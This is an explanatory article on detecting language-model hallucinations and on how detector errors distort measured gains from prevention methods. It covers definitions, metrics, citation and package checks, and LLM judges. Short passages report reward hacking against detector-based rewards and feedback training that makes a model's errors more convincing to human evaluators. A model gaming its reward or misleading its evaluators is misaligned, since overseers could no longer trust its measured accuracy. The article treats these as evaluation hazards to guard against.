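# Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Language Models: How to Tell Whether Prevention Works

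## What hallucinations, detectors and prevention methods are

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The text usually reads smoothly whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model was meant to follow. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. When they asked three popular models for the title of his dissertation, each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong.

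The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. Researchers in machine translation first used the word for translations unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. Since the arrival of general-purpose chatbots, in many papers it has simply meant a fluent falsehood. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give an example of how these meanings can conflict. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu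 and colleagues ask what a developer has measured if it then announces that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%".

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input it received. Suppose a model's training data end in 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer became false after the Paris games of 2024, but Bang and colleagues would call it outdated rather than hallucinated. The broader definition above counts it as a hallucination because the reader still receives a falsehood. The narrow definition lets testers avoid settling what is true of the world, but it is hard to apply in practice because they have to know what was in the training data. Bang and colleagues have to assume that Wikipedia was included.

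Researchers also disagree about whether claims that nobody can check are hallucinations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, count all such claims as hallucinations to keep the rule clear, but they acknowledge that this is harsh when the claim is something like an idea for a research paper. There is less disagreement about answers that are merely unhelpful, which are not hallucinations. A model that describes the capital of France as "the capital of a European country" has been vague, and one that replies "I am not sure" has abstained, or declined to answer.

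### Faithfulness and factual correctness

A statement is faithful if a given source supports it. It is factually correct if it is true of the world, whatever the source contains. Statements usually have both properties or neither, so the exceptions are easy to miss.

Alansari and Luqman (2025) give an example in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. A user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the reference answer gives only the author's name. The model answers that Jane Austen wrote it and that she completed the manuscript in 1797. Austen did finish a first version of the novel that year, so a grader checking for factual correctness passes the answer, but one checking for faithfulness to the reference fails it because the reference contains no date.

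Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn the two criteria into rules for a whole answer:

- Under faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support.
- Under factual correctness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that contradicts the reference, or at least one specific, checkable detail that is false.

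The two rules agree on most answers. If the question is the capital of France and the reference is "Paris", then "Lyon" fails under both. So does "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is invented, even though the main answer is correct. The rules disagree when an answer adds a true detail that isn't in the reference, as with Austen's manuscript, and the choice of rule alone can change the labels on a large share of a test set.

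A summary can also be faithful but false if it accurately repeats a mistake in the source document. Whether a tester should check for faithfulness or truth depends on the task. A summary of a contract should stick to the contract, while a reply to a general-knowledge question should be true, and it may include true details that a one-word reference answer leaves out.

### The units that can be counted

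After choosing a criterion, a tester still has to decide what to count. If a three-sentence answer makes ten claims and one is false, the hallucination rate is 100 per cent when counting whole answers, 33 per cent when counting sentences, and 10 per cent when counting claims.

The whole answer is the simplest unit. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers from models that use outside software tools, follows the usual rule that an answer counts as hallucinated if any passage in it is. This rule suits a decision about whether to show an answer to a user, but it makes the hallucination rate depend heavily on length, so a model can improve its score by writing less. If every claim has a 2 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others, then 2 per cent of one-claim answers and 45 per cent of thirty-claim answers contain a hallucination (1 − 0.98³⁰).

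Sentence verdicts narrow down where an error is, but a sentence may contain several facts, some right and some wrong. A span is a run of words inside the answer, and it can be as short as a single name. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) gathered 6,461 answers in which people had marked the hallucinated spans. In the part of the collection where models had turned structured data into prose, the average answer had 182 words, of which about 7 were hallucinated. An editor who knows which words those are can fix them and keep the other 175 or so, instead of throwing out the whole answer.

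People disagree about where an error span begins and ends. If a date has one wrong digit, they might mark the digit, the whole date or the clause around it. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared different people's marks on the same English answers. In 22 per cent of the pairs that differed, both people had marked the same places, but one had drawn tighter boundaries. Some researchers avoid part of this problem by marking only items with fairly clear boundaries, such as names, dates and citations.

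An atomic claim is a single checkable statement taken from a longer answer. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains at least two, that she was born in Warsaw and that she won two Nobel Prizes. Claims are useful for fact-checking because each can be looked up separately. But splitting an answer differently changes the number of claims, which is the denominator of a claim-level rate, so two such rates are comparable only if both use the same splitting procedure. Verdicts on individual claims can be combined into a verdict on the whole answer, since any false claim makes the answer false, but a tester can't work out from a verdict on the whole answer which claim was false.

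### Detectors and prevention methods

A detector is any procedure, automatic or human, that marks a model's output as hallucinated or not. Some detectors check the output against evidence, such as a supplied document, a reference answer or web search results. An LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to grade another model's output, often makes the comparison. The others look for signs of error in the model that wrote the answer. They may measure its uncertainty, for example by how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. Or they may use a small classifier called a probe to read its activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing.

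A prevention method is a change to a model, its training or its inputs that is meant to make it hallucinate less. Many papers say "mitigation" instead. There are four main kinds:

- Retrieval fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, so that the answer can draw on them.
- Abstention has the model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, which, as Bang and colleagues point out, removes false statements without adding any knowledge.
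- Changed decoding leaves the model alone and alters the rule that picks each next piece of text, as in *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), a method for keeping answers closer to the text the user has supplied.
- Training adjusts the model itself, for example by rewarding it for correcting its own false claims.

Developers often combine them. A model can retrieve documents and still abstain when the documents don't contain the answer.

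### How to score a detector

Testing a detector requires a set of outputs that already carry labels. A label is the verdict, hallucinated or not, that the tester treats as the truth. Suppose there are 100 answers, of which 20 are hallucinated and 80 are sound, and a detector flags 24 of them. The outcomes fit in a small grid, known as a confusion table:

| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
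| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags (16 of 20, or 80 per cent). Specificity is the share of sound answers that it does not flag (72 of 80, or 90 per cent). The 8 sound answers that it flags are false positives, so the false-positive rate is 8 of 80, or 10 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations (16 of 24, or 67 per cent).

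F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one score between 0 and 1. It is twice their product divided by their sum:

F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 ÷ (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

Because F1 is a harmonic mean, a detector can't earn a high score by doing well on only one of the two. Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. A detector that never flags anything would have 80% accuracy on these 100 answers, but its F1 would be 0 because it would catch no hallucinations. Huang and Lane chose F1 because most words in their answers are sound, and they did not want that majority to dominate the score.

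F1 has its own weakness, because it depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose the same detector checks 100 answers, of which only 10 are hallucinations. At the same sensitivity and specificity, it catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 sound answers. Precision drops to 8 of 17, or 47 per cent, and F1 drops to 0.59, even though the detector is as good as before. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the proportion of hallucinations, though they can change if the new answers contain harder errors.

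Many detectors give each answer a suspicion score, and the user chooses the threshold above which an answer is flagged. A lower threshold catches more hallucinations but raises more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank hallucinated answers above sound ones, without fixing a threshold. Pairing each of the 20 hallucinated answers with each of the 80 sound ones gives 1,600 pairs. If the hallucinated answer has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUROC is 1,440 ÷ 1,600, or 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Even with a good AUROC, the user still has to find a threshold that works.

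*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) studied invented software components in code written by models. Its LLM judge had a recall of 93 per cent and a precision of 89 per cent against human labels on 138 responses. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues tested the web-searching model that produced their labels by planting 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It found 729 of them, a sensitivity of 81 per cent, and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged items, a specificity of 84 per cent. The probes they then trained reached an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.71 for a method based on the model's uncertainty. Both AUROC figures measure agreement with the web-searching model's labels, including its mistakes.

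### Three uses of a detector

The same detector can measure how often a model hallucinates, filter the model's answers, or supply a reward during training, and the detector's mistakes cause different problems in each case.

To measure a hallucination rate, the tester runs the detector over a batch of answers and reports the share it flags. Only the total matters for this purpose, so errors can cancel out. The detector in the table would give a rate of 24 per cent when the true rate is 20. If it had missed 4 hallucinations and wrongly flagged only 4 sound answers, the reported rate would have been exactly 20 per cent, even though the detector was wrong about 8 answers. The word "benchmark" can mean either a test of models, such as HalluLens, which scores models on their answers to its questions, or a test of detectors, such as SHAM-Bench, which scores detectors on answers that humans have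 labelled.

A filter acts on the detector's verdict on each answer, withholding flagged answers or sending them back for correction. Applied to the 100 answers above, it would hold back 24, including 8 that were fine, and let through 76, including 4 hallucinations. About 5 per cent of the answers users see would then contain a hallucination, down from 20 per cent, although the model has not changed. Obeso and colleagues built a trial version of such a system, in which a probe monitors the text as the model writes it and the system abstains when the risk appears high.

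A training reward is a number that training adjusts the model to increase, so a detector that supplies it affects what the model learns to write. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes detectors, which are meant to locate errors, from reward models, which are meant to improve the next version of the model, though a detector that scores every small piece of text could do both. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use separate probes for the two jobs in one system. One set picks out claims that are probably false while the model writes, and another scores the model's attempts to retract or correct them, which provides the reward. When a detector supplies the reward, the errors it misses also affect the model's training, whereas a filter would only let them through. If the detector in the table supplied the reward,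 the 4 hallucinations it missed would receive the full reward, the 8 sound answers it flagged would be penalised, and further training would favour whatever the 4 had in common. Raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

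## Why a test of prevention depends on a detector

To test whether a prevention method works, a tester compares the model's hallucination rates with and without it. The tester measures each rate by counting the answers that a detector flags. The detector's mistakes affect both counts, so the measured change can be larger or smaller than the real one. Unless the tester knows how the detector errs on these answers, they can't tell how much of a reported improvement is real.

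Several groups of researchers put detection ahead of prevention, though not all for this reason. Bang and colleagues wrote in their HalluLens paper that a "comprehensive, reliable, and ungameable evaluation is the first step toward effective mitigation". In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) put the field's questions about detection first, then source, then mitigation. According to the survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), developers must identify and understand the sources of hallucination before they can mitigate it.

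The survey's claim about diagnosis has exceptions. A developer can add retrieval to a model because documents seem likely to help, without having detected any errors. But the developer still has to count errors to show that retrieval did help. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that reported improvements "may reflect bias from judgment errors rather than genuine model gains".

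### From the true rate to the flagged rate

The answers that a detector flags are a mixture of real hallucinations and false positives. As a share of all answers, the real ones come to the sensitivity times the true hallucination rate. The false positives come to the share of sound answers that the detector wrongly flags, which is 1 minus the specificity, times the share of answers that are sound. Adding the two gives:

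flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Medical researchers use the same relation to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply it to LLM judges in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and credit the resulting estimator to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

Suppose a tester runs the detector from the previous section (sensitivity 0.8, specificity 0.9) on 1,000 answers from a model that hallucinates in 30 per cent of them. The tester then adds a prevention method and collects another 1,000 answers. The table shows two possible results.

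| | True rate | Sensitivity | Hallucinations flagged | Sound answers flagged | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 30% | 0.8 | 240 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 31% |
| (a) The method halves the true rate | 15% | 0.8 | 120 of 150 | 85 of 850 | 20.5% |
| (b) The method only makes errors harder to spot | 30% | 0.5 | 150 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 22% |

In case (a) the method is better than it looks, because the true rate falls by half (15 points) while the flagged rate falls by only about a third (10.5 points). Li (2026) gives the general rule in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. If sensitivity and specificity are the same with and without the method, the flagged difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.7 here. As long as this factor is above zero, the flagged rate changes in the same direction as the true rate. If sensitivity and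 specificity were both 0.6, the flagged difference would be only a fifth of the true difference.

The flagged rate is also a poor estimate of how often the model hallucinates. This detector would flag 10 per cent of the answers from a model that never hallucinated. Its misses and false positives cancel out when the true rate is 33 per cent, by Lee and colleagues' formula. Below that rate, the detector flags too many answers, and the overestimate grows as the true rate falls.

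In case (b) the model hallucinates as often as before, but the flagged rate drops by 9 points. A method could have this effect unintentionally. Detectors that look for variation between attempts will miss an error that the model repeats every time, so a method that makes the model more consistent can hide errors without correcting any. Someone who sees only the flags could hardly tell the two cases apart, because the flagged rate ends at 20.5 per cent in one and 22 per cent in the other.

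In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) finds the source of the false improvement by subtracting missed hallucinations from false positives in each condition. Without the method, the result is 70 − 60, so the detector flags 10 answers too many in 1,000. In case (b), the result is 70 − 150, so it flags 80 too few. This change of 90 answers in 1,000 in the detector's bias accounts for the entire apparent gain.

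Detector errors can also hide a real improvement. Suppose a method halves the true hallucination rate but leads the model to add true, unusual details that the detector tends to flag. If the detector's specificity falls from 0.9 to 0.78, the flagged rate is 30.7 per cent, and the method appears to have had no effect.

Asking more questions doesn't solve this, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the detector's bias. Bang and colleagues ran their short-answer test three times on each model, with newly generated questions each time, and the results had an average standard deviation of about one per cent. This shows that the test is repeatable, but a detector with a consistent bias would also give repeatable results.

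### Evidence that a detector's errors can change

Case (b) matters only if a detector's sensitivity can differ between the two conditions. The closest evidence on hallucinations comes from *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* by Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026). They tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, by asking each factual question in many wordings and under several instructions and decoding settings. They called an error a confabulation if the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt.

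Confabulations made up 36 per cent of the wrongly answered questions when the models were not invited to say "I don't know". An instruction inviting that answer cut the share to 4 per cent, because the models expressed doubt on most of the others. Kim and colleagues then ran seven uncertainty-based detectors, which on average missed 34 per cent of the original confabulations and 50 per cent of those that remained after the instruction. The detectors worked from the original question in both cases, so the instruction did not directly affect their results. The confabulations that remain when a model may abstain are harder for these detectors to find.

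A prevention method that relies on abstention would tend to leave errors of that kind behind. A detector's sensitivity measured on the unmodified model would then overstate its sensitivity on the modified one. The seven detectors varied widely around those averages, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Kim and colleagues also found an effect in the opposite direction, with detectors giving their highest suspicion scores to answers in which the model expressed doubt, higher than to confident errors. Flags on admissions of ignorance are false positives. A method that replaces false statements with "I'm not sure" could therefore remove many hallucinations while the detectors still flag nearly as many answers as before.

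Changing the prompt alone may change a detector's error rate. Crayton asked six models about 180 nonexistent cities, films and scientists, using prompts that ranged from neutral to insistent, and had an automatic scorer flag unsupported claims. The scorer had an F1 of 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 responses, measured against a separate LLM judge's verdicts. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6 per cent under one prompt (1 of 38) to 33.3 per cent under another (7 of 21), although with counts this small the difference could be due to chance.

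Crayton's matched comparison, which used the same 300 model-question pairs under each prompt, is stronger evidence. A prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one when measured by the scorer, but only 2.3 points more when measured by the LLM judge, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Two other comparisons went in the same direction under both detectors. No person labelled the responses, so the 7-point gap shows only that the two detectors gave different results, and the judge's result may be the inaccurate one.

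Coding offers a firmer reference, because a tester can run the code. Li compared three LLM judges with the results of software tests on repairs by 35 coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks on their own. The arithmetic of the comparison is the same as for hallucinations, although a failed repair is not a hallucination. Li examined 20 pairs of versions with each judge, and in 32 of the 60 cases the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight cases the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the software tests could not establish. The judges also accepted failed repairs more often when the repairs came from more capable agents. If the same is true of factual errors, a better model will make mistakes that are harder to catch, and part of its measured improvement will be an instance of case (b).

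The measured difference between two models can also depend on the judge. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five LLM judges checked 200 answers from each of two models acting as a dental hygiene coach. Their flag rates ranged from 3.5 to 39 per cent. All five flagged Qwen3-8B more often than Granite-4.1-8B. The gap was 17.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol. For the other four judges it was 1 to 3.5 points, which could have been chance. A developer who replaced Qwen3-8B with Granite-4.1-8B could therefore report a large reduction in hallucinations or almost none, depending on the judge.

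Judges sometimes disagree about how often a model hallucinates but agree on how much a method reduces hallucinations. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) presents RADAR, a method for reducing hallucinations in answers about satellite and aerial images. GPT-5.2 was a stricter judge than Qwen3-max, especially of faulty reasoning, but the reductions they measured were similar, at about 11.9 and 12.7 per cent. We would expect this if each judge's errors were much the same with and without the method.

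Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with human labels, because two judges can share a bias, such as a preference for long, well-organised answers. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a comparison of methods for reducing hallucinations in industrial use, acknowledges this risk. GPT-5-chat both wrote and judged the answers, and one method produced longer answers than the rest. A human reviewer checked 20 of that method's trials and confirmed the direction of the verdicts, but found the judge somewhat lenient about wordiness.

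### Known answers, exact checks and human readers

Many tests may not need anything this elaborate. One example question in HalluLens is "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" The answer is President Harry Truman, and anyone with an answer key can check whether the model gave it. With a few thousand such questions, a tester can compare a model with and without a prevention method and avoid the difficult problem of detecting hallucinations in free text.

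This is a good reason to use such questions, but the grader that compares the answer with the key is itself a detector. It is usually a more accurate one, but its errors still tend in a particular direction. Valjakka and colleagues compared several automatic graders with human labels of factual correctness. The errors of a score based on word overlap with the reference were mostly missed hallucinations, while those of a strict test of whether one text logically implies another were mostly false alarms. The direction of LLM judges' errors depended partly on their instructions. When the instructions asked about factual correctness instead of faithfulness, the commercial models raised fewer false alarms, but Llama-3-8B began to miss more hallucinations than it raised false alarms.

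The answer key can be wrong too. Bang and colleagues had a language model write their questions and answers, and found errors in 2.8 per cent of the answers they checked. That hardly matters when a model is wrong half the time. But suppose a method cuts a model's true error rate from 4 to 2 per cent, and the grader marks the model wrong on every question where the key is wrong. The measured rate would fall from about 6.7 to 4.7 per cent, a reduction of about 30 per cent instead of 50.

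A simple check for the right answer also fails to separate false answers from refusals, since neither contains the right answer. In the HalluLens results, Llama-3.3-70B answered 40 per cent of the short questions correctly and Llama-3.1-405B only 32 per cent, so a grader that counts correct answers would rank the 70B model higher. But the 405B model refused far more often and gave false answers to about 12 per cent of the questions, compared with about 40 per cent for the 70B model. To measure hallucination, a grader has to recognise refusals as well as right answers, and it can misjudge either.

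Testers can check some outputs with almost no judgement. They can look up a cited article in a catalogue of publications, or a software package in its registry. If the catalogue or registry is complete, the sensitivity and specificity of this check for invented names are close to 1, and the flagged rate is close to the true rate. But these outputs are a small part of what models write. A lookup can show that an article exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it, and most statements in a biography or a summary aren't listed in any register.

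The remaining alternative is to have people read the answers, with no automatic detector. Human readers are still a detector, though they may well be the best one available. The main difficulty is scale. Chen and colleagues consider it infeasible to have people verify every answer in a large test, and point out that a small hand-labelled set by itself gives an imprecise estimate. By a standard sample-size calculation, a tester needs about 1,250 labelled answers in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 30 to 25 per cent. A fall from 30 to 15 per cent needs only about 120 in each, so hand labelling is practical for a method with a large effect.

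People's mistakes in judging outputs also depend on what they read. Li cites 2025 work by Wen and colleagues in which training a model on human feedback could make human evaluators more likely to accept its wrong outputs. When this happens, human readers are in the same position as the detector in case (b), because the training has made the model's errors more convincing to them.

### The objection from mainstream benchmarks

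Kalai and colleagues raise a different kind of objection in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, arguing that hallucinations persist mainly because of how the field scores ordinary tests of ability. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is unsure does best to guess. They looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when unsure and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher on nearly every leaderboard, so a developer who wants a high ranking will choose it, even if a specialised hallucination test clearly favours the other. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how mainstream benchmarks are scored instead of adding more hallucination tests. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps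 Making Up Facts* states the conclusion more bluntly, saying that the focus on better detection, "while valuable, misses the bigger picture".

A later experiment supports their account of the incentives. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple prevention method on four leading models of the time, using the 4,326 questions of the factual test SimpleQA. The model answered each question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The scores for Grok 4 imply that its wrong answers fell from about 47 to 15 per cent of the questions. Its correct answers also fell, from 49 to 36 per cent. On a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, Grok 4 would therefore have scored lower with the method, even though it gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers. The other three models also made fewer errors and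 had lower accuracy.

If this is right, better detectors alone will not make developers adopt methods that work. But a test of prevention measures only whether a method reduces hallucinations, not whether developers have a reason to adopt it. Kalai and colleagues say that their argument does not diminish existing work on hallucination evaluations.

Their remedy also needs a detector, because they propose telling the model in advance how the test will score errors and abstentions, and the scorer must then decide which answers are errors. Their notes on the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, record that they used the standard SimpleQA grading prompt for their own experiment, which means a language model decided which answers were wrong. Kalai and colleagues had noted in the 2025 paper that language models used as graders may occasionally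 mark an incorrect bluff as correct. A bluff misgraded in this way gets full marks under any scoring rule.

The Grok 4 result shows that, even with a perfect detector of false statements, a tester must also count the correct answers a model no longer gives. The method reduced wrong answers by 32 points but also reduced correct ones by 13, and whether that is a good exchange depends on how the model is used. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) similarly argues that claimed reductions in hallucinations often only move a model along an existing trade-off, for instance by making it refuse more questions.

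### How accurate the detector has to be

Researchers can make progress on prevention without first solving detection in general, so the strongest form of the claim fails under these objections. Developers can invent methods without a detector and test some of them with an answer key, a catalogue or a few hundred hand-labelled answers. But they still need a measure that is valid for the outputs they are comparing.

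How accurate the detector must be depends on the claim. A mediocre detector is enough to show that a method helps if its error rates are the same with and without the method, because the measured difference is then smaller than the true one but has the same sign. To estimate how much the method helps, the tester needs to know those error rates and correct the flagged rates for them. Both claims require checking the detector against trusted labels on answers from both conditions. A high F1 on someone else's test set doesn't establish what the error rates are on these answers or whether they are the same in both conditions.

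Crayton suggests recording a detector's validity together with what it counts, the two prompts it compares, the cases used and how the tester sampled them. If any of these changes, the detector needs to be checked again. For example, a grader that has passed a check on short trivia answers may work well for comparing two versions of a model on trivia, but the tester would have to check it again before using it on biographies.

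## Detectors that check answers against evidence

The simplest detectors that use evidence look up a cited court case, paper or software package in a database. To check a claim about the case or paper, a detector has to find a relevant text and decide whether it supports the claim.

### Looking things up in a database

Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a service that looks up American court cases. The service first picks out everything in a text that looks like a case citation, such as "576 U.S. 644", which stands for volume 576, page 644 of the *United States Reports*. It then looks each one up in a database of about 18 million citations. For "576 U.S. 644" it returns the record of *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case on same-sex marriage. For "1 U.S. 200" it returns "not found", and for "1 H. 150" it returns two cases, because "H." can stand for more than one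 series of reports. The service does not cover statutes or law journals. A match shows only that some case has that citation, so the user still has to compare the case's name with the name in the model's answer.

A citation that the program can't find may still be real. In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), a reviewer tried a tool that searches the same database. It flagged the citations the reviewer had made up, but gave the same message for real cases that a brief cited only by their numbers in the commercial database Westlaw. It also rejected real cases because the brief abbreviated their names.

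Tools that check academic references have the same problem. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from wrong titles and identifiers to works they could not verify.

| Tool | Problem references flagged | Sound references flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
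|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 | 97% | 49% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 | 94% | 52% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 | 88% | 61% |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 | 73% | 25% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 | 55% | 72% |

By Li's rule, a difference measured with RefChecker would be 0.46 times the true difference. The factor for HalRef is slightly below zero, because it flagged sound references about as often as faulty ones. On documents like these, a drop in the rate at which HalRef flags references would not be evidence that the true rate of faulty references had dropped. The test covered only three documents, and HalRef's developer designed it for papers in the format of one group of conferences, which may explain part of its result. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' errors mainly to faulty extraction of references from PDFs and to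 gaps in the databases.

The false flags would be a bigger problem in ordinary papers, where invented references are much rarer. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references and estimated that 0.39 per cent of those in arXiv preprints were invented as of August 2025. If RefChecker's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 38 of the 39 invented references in 10,000 such references, along with about 5,000 sound ones.

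Zhao and colleagues also had to deal with false flags. They first searched two large indexes and failed to find 4.9 per cent of the references. When they checked some of these by hand, many turned out to be non-academic sources or titles that their program had misread. Removing those sources and correcting the titles left 1.54 per cent unmatched, and they searched Google Scholar for these. Some real references still had no match, so they took the unmatched rate from before the spread of language models as a baseline and counted only the later rise above it as hallucinated. This corrects the total but doesn't identify which references are invented. It also requires papers from before models could have written the references. A tester comparing two versions of a model would need another way to measure how often the search misses real works.

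Software registries are more complete than indexes of papers because the standard install commands fetch packages from them, but the registries change daily. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often five models named Python and JavaScript packages that did not exist. Earlier versions of the study compared the names with saved lists, so they counted as invented any package registered after the lists were made. They also counted some correct code as wrong, because a package's import name can differ from its registry name (programmers import Pillow as PIL, for example). When Churilov checked the live registries and allowed for import names, every model's rate fell by about a fifth, to between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of package mentions.

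A check against a live registry can also miss a hallucination if someone has since registered the invented name. Attackers deliberately register names that models tend to invent and publish malicious code under them. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) acknowledges that the registry look-up in its package checker can't detect such names. Churilov therefore compared each package's creation date with when the model wrote the name, and counted any package created afterwards as a hallucination. Only about 1 per cent of the hallucinated names had been registered within six months, too few to change the measured rates much. The date test would still miss a malicious package registered before the model wrote its name, so Churilov also searched records of known malicious packages.

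Functions are harder to look up than packages because a model can define its own functions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, note that a search for a single function call may find nothing even though the model defined that function earlier in the same answer. They therefore give the whole answer to an LLM judge with web search. The judge looks for errors such as a call to `pandas.read_jsonl`, a plausible name for a function that pandas does not have.

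In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson sort faulty legal citations into five types. A database look-up can find only cases that don't exist and citations that belong to a different case from the one named. A checker needs the text of the court's opinion to find wrong page numbers, misquotations and real cases cited for something they did not decide.

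In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested GPT-5 as an agent that could search legal databases and the web. Most of the test passages came from briefs filed before 2022, in which they had planted errors. They changed an invented citation everywhere it appeared in a brief, so that the agent could not find the error by comparing mentions. The agent caught all the nonexistent cases, 97 per cent of the mismatched names, 84 per cent of the misrepresented cases and 83 per cent of the misquotations, but only 18 per cent of the wrong page numbers. Free databases often leave out the official page numbers, so a more capable model with the same sources would probably do little better on these.

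### Comparing a sentence with a source

If the tester already has the source, such as a document the model was asked to summarise, the detector only has to compare the model's answer with it. An entailment model is a language model, usually a small one, trained to judge whether one text entails another, meaning that the second follows from the first.

*MiniCheck* (2024), which presents such a detector, gives an example from an interview about airline delays. One speaker says that airlines consider both weather and labour problems outside their control. Another accepts the excuse about weather but not the one about labour. A summary of the interview states that airlines blame both, "but experts disagree". Most of that sentence is right, but nobody in the interview disagreed about the weather. To catch the error, a detector has to check each part of the sentence and combine several lines of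 the interview.

MiniCheck scores whether a document supports a sentence. The sentence counts as supported if the score is above a threshold, normally 0.5. When there are several documents, support from any one of them is enough. To create training examples with evidence spread over several sentences, the developers had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact in a claim, so that the fact followed only from both together. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the pairs. Leaving out one sentence of a pair produced a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. The largest MiniCheck model with published cost figures has 770 million parameters and checks text for about 1/400 of what GPT-4 costs.

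MiniCheck gives the same verdict, "unsupported", to a sentence that contradicts the document and to one that the document doesn't cover. This suits measuring faithfulness, but a tester measuring factual correctness can't tell from the verdict whether the sentence is false. MiniCheck also scores each sentence on its own, so the tester may need to replace "He" in a sentence such as "He resigned in 1974" with the person's name before scoring it.

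Kovács and Recski (2025) built LettuceDetect, a detector that marks words instead of whole sentences. It reads the source, the question and the answer together, and estimates the probability that the source does not support each word or part of a word in the answer. It then joins neighbouring pieces with a probability above 0.5 into a span. They trained it on RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 answers in which people had marked the hallucinated spans. In one answer, the annotator marked "the highest 75%" because, according to the source, the third quartile separates the lowest 75 per cent of the data from the highest 25 per cent. LettuceDetect can process 30 to 60 answers a second on a single graphics processor, so a tester can run it on every answer in a large test. Its accuracy drops on most kinds of text outside its training data, as Huang and Lane found for several trained detectors.

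### LLM judges

An LLM judge makes the same comparison with a general-purpose model. The tester writes a prompt containing the source, the answer and the criterion, and the model returns a verdict, usually with a reason. The tester doesn't have to train anything and can switch from faithfulness to factual correctness by rewriting the instructions. However, the wording of the instructions affects the errors the judge makes.

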